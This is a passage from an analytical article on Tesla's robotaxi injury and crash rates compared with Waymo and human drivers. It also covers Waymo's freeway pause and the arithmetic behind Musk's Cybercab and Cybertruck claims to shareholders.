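| Humans, by Tesla's estimate | 3.1 million | 9 expected | 2.9 |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 185 | 0.7 |
| Tesla, federal reports to September | nearly 2 million | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tesla, by Musk's account | over 10 million | 0 | 0 |

Tesla's injury crash rate in the federal reports looks slightly lower than Waymo's, but one injury is far too few to compare the two. Tesla's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 2.8 per million miles. The top of that range is below both estimates for human drivers, though only just below Tesla's estimate. If the robotaxis had injury crashes at the rate Tesla estimates for human drivers, the chance of their having at most one in two million miles would be only about 2 per cent. This is fairly good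 evidence that they hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

Several things make the comparison with human drivers uncertain. A robotaxi is empty on its way to a passenger, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who can be hurt. Tesla chooses where and when its cars run, and remote workers help them when they have trouble. An injury may take months to appear in full in the records, as one did in 2025. The federal reports also stop in September, before the robotaxis drove about four-fifths of the ten million miles. If the pothole injury turns out to be the only one in those ten million miles, the upper limit on the injury rate will be about 0.5 per million miles, far below any estimate for human drivers.

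Ten million miles are much less informative about deaths. Human drivers have roughly one death every 80 million miles, so they would have an 88 per cent chance of covering ten million without one. A robotaxi ten times as deadly would still have a 29 per cent chance. Tesla would need about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. At its average rate since mid-October, that would take about four more years.

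### Crashes without a monitor

Crashes of every kind are more common than injuries, so the crash rate is more precise than the injury rate. Motorhead counted 24 driverless Tesla crashes in the federal reports: three a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla's cars had driven nearly two million driverless miles by then, which works out to about one crash every 83,000 miles, compared with about one every 57,000 when monitors were aboard. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that removing the monitors made crashes more common.

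Motorhead's headline says the robotaxis have become less safe than humans, and its summary says that crashes rose faster than mileage. That seems right for August, when the robotaxis drove roughly 450,000 miles and crashed about once every 50,000. But in September they drove about a million miles and had six crashes, or about one every 170,000 miles. Tesla might still add to the September reports, and one month is too short to establish a trend, but the September figures contradict the claim that the robotaxis were getting steadily worse.

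In July, Elluswamy told investors that the incidents so far had involved other road users hitting stationary Teslas. This fits the two June crashes in the federal data, but not all of the later ones. In one later crash, the car hit a pothole in Dallas without another road user causing it.

The five crashes with remote drivers in control, three of them since January 2026, are more direct evidence of how much the cars drive themselves. Tesla told the regulator each time that its self-driving system was engaged, and in two of the five reports it didn't mark a remote operator. Motorhead checked more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox and found no crash with a remote person driving. Remote staff at rival companies don't usually drive, so they have little opportunity to crash a car. But a company that can leave the driving to the software will also find it easier to run thousands of cars.

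### Waymo's head start

After Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin in the week to 18 October, Musk wrote that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Waymo had averaged 406,000 miles a week there, but *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) points out that this average covered April to June. Musk was therefore comparing Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's average from months earlier. Tesla may well have overtaken Waymo in Austin by October, but nobody outside Waymo could know without its autumn figures.

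Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week nationally in the second quarter, seven times Tesla's best week up to 18 October. Waymo drove more in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla did in all its cities combined. If Tesla's ten million miles were all driverless, the gap then narrowed quickly, with Tesla averaging about 1.1 million a week from mid-October to early December. That is more than a quarter of Waymo's second-quarter rate, though Waymo has probably grown since June.

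Kothari notes that Waymo took ten years to reach its first ten million miles, while Tesla's robotaxis took less than a year and a half. Tesla's pace is impressive, but Waymo had to develop the idea of a driverless taxi service, and Tesla could put its software in cars it was already mass-producing. The number of miles each company adds now is a better measure of their current positions than how long each took to reach ten million.

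Waymo's safety record is also much better established. Its analysis of more than 220 million miles up to March 2026 found that its cars were in 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same places. A later update from Waymo puts the reduction at 95 per cent, or 55 fewer such crashes. On the same assumption about mileage, human drivers would have about two such crashes in ten million miles. Tesla would therefore need several times its present mileage before a clean record on serious injuries meant much. Waymo did this analysis itself, but the insurance institute IIHS also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

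By November Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, but kept its cars running on city streets.

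The freeway incidents wouldn't appear in injury counts, but they were serious enough to interrupt part of Waymo's service. They happened after Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles, which suggests that Tesla will also meet situations it didn't encounter in its first ten million miles. Roadworks are a particular worry because they change the road without warning and often require drivers to follow gestures or improvised signs.

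### What Musk told shareholders about the truck and the taxi

At the 3 December meeting, audience members shouted for Tesla to save the Cybertruck. Musk replied that the line hadn't closed yet and that production would continue for a while, but not forever. He gave no new date, so the end of summer 2027 remains the latest plan. He also promised that Tesla would keep supporting existing Cybertrucks, Model S cars and Model X cars, which was clearer than anything he had said about support in November.

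Musk also explained the "opportunity cost", saying that the same effort put into the Cybercab would produce about five times as many vehicles and ten times the profit. 财联社 reports that he named engineers, suppliers and manufacturing capacity as the scarce resources, a broader list than the "room" in his original post. This makes his explanation more convincing, because Tesla was probably shorter of engineers than of space.

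Musk's comparison of five times the vehicles and ten times the profit implies that each Cybercab would earn twice as much profit as each Cybertruck. If a Cybertruck earns $15,400, as it would at Tesla's average margin, a Cybercab would have to earn about $30,800. That is more than its $29,990 price, so Tesla couldn't make that profit by selling the car. Running it as a taxi could earn that much in a little over two years in the central case, but never in the case with higher running costs. Musk's comparison therefore depends on the taxi business succeeding.

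By early December, Tesla's robotaxi service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, one more than when the company announced the Cybertruck wind-down, and it had just added the Austin suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. Musk said the Cybercab would go to Las Vegas and Arizona after Miami. Las Vegas will add little at first unless Nevada raises its ten-car limit for Tesla. Musk has also said that Tesla plans a Model Y without a steering wheel or pedals, according to Kothari. It would raise the same legal questions as the Cybercab, but Tesla could presumably build it without using the Cybertruck's factory space.

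Musk forecast that the Cybercab would provide about 15 per cent of Tesla's revenue in the long term, the Optimus robot about 80 per cent and everything else about 5 per cent. He called these rough estimates. If everything else stayed at $103.6 billion a year, Tesla's total revenue now, the Cybercab would have to bring in about $311 billion, three times as much. At $1 a mile and 100 paid miles a day each, that would take about 8.5 million Cybercabs, more than 8,000 times as many as Tesla had in Texas when Musk spoke.
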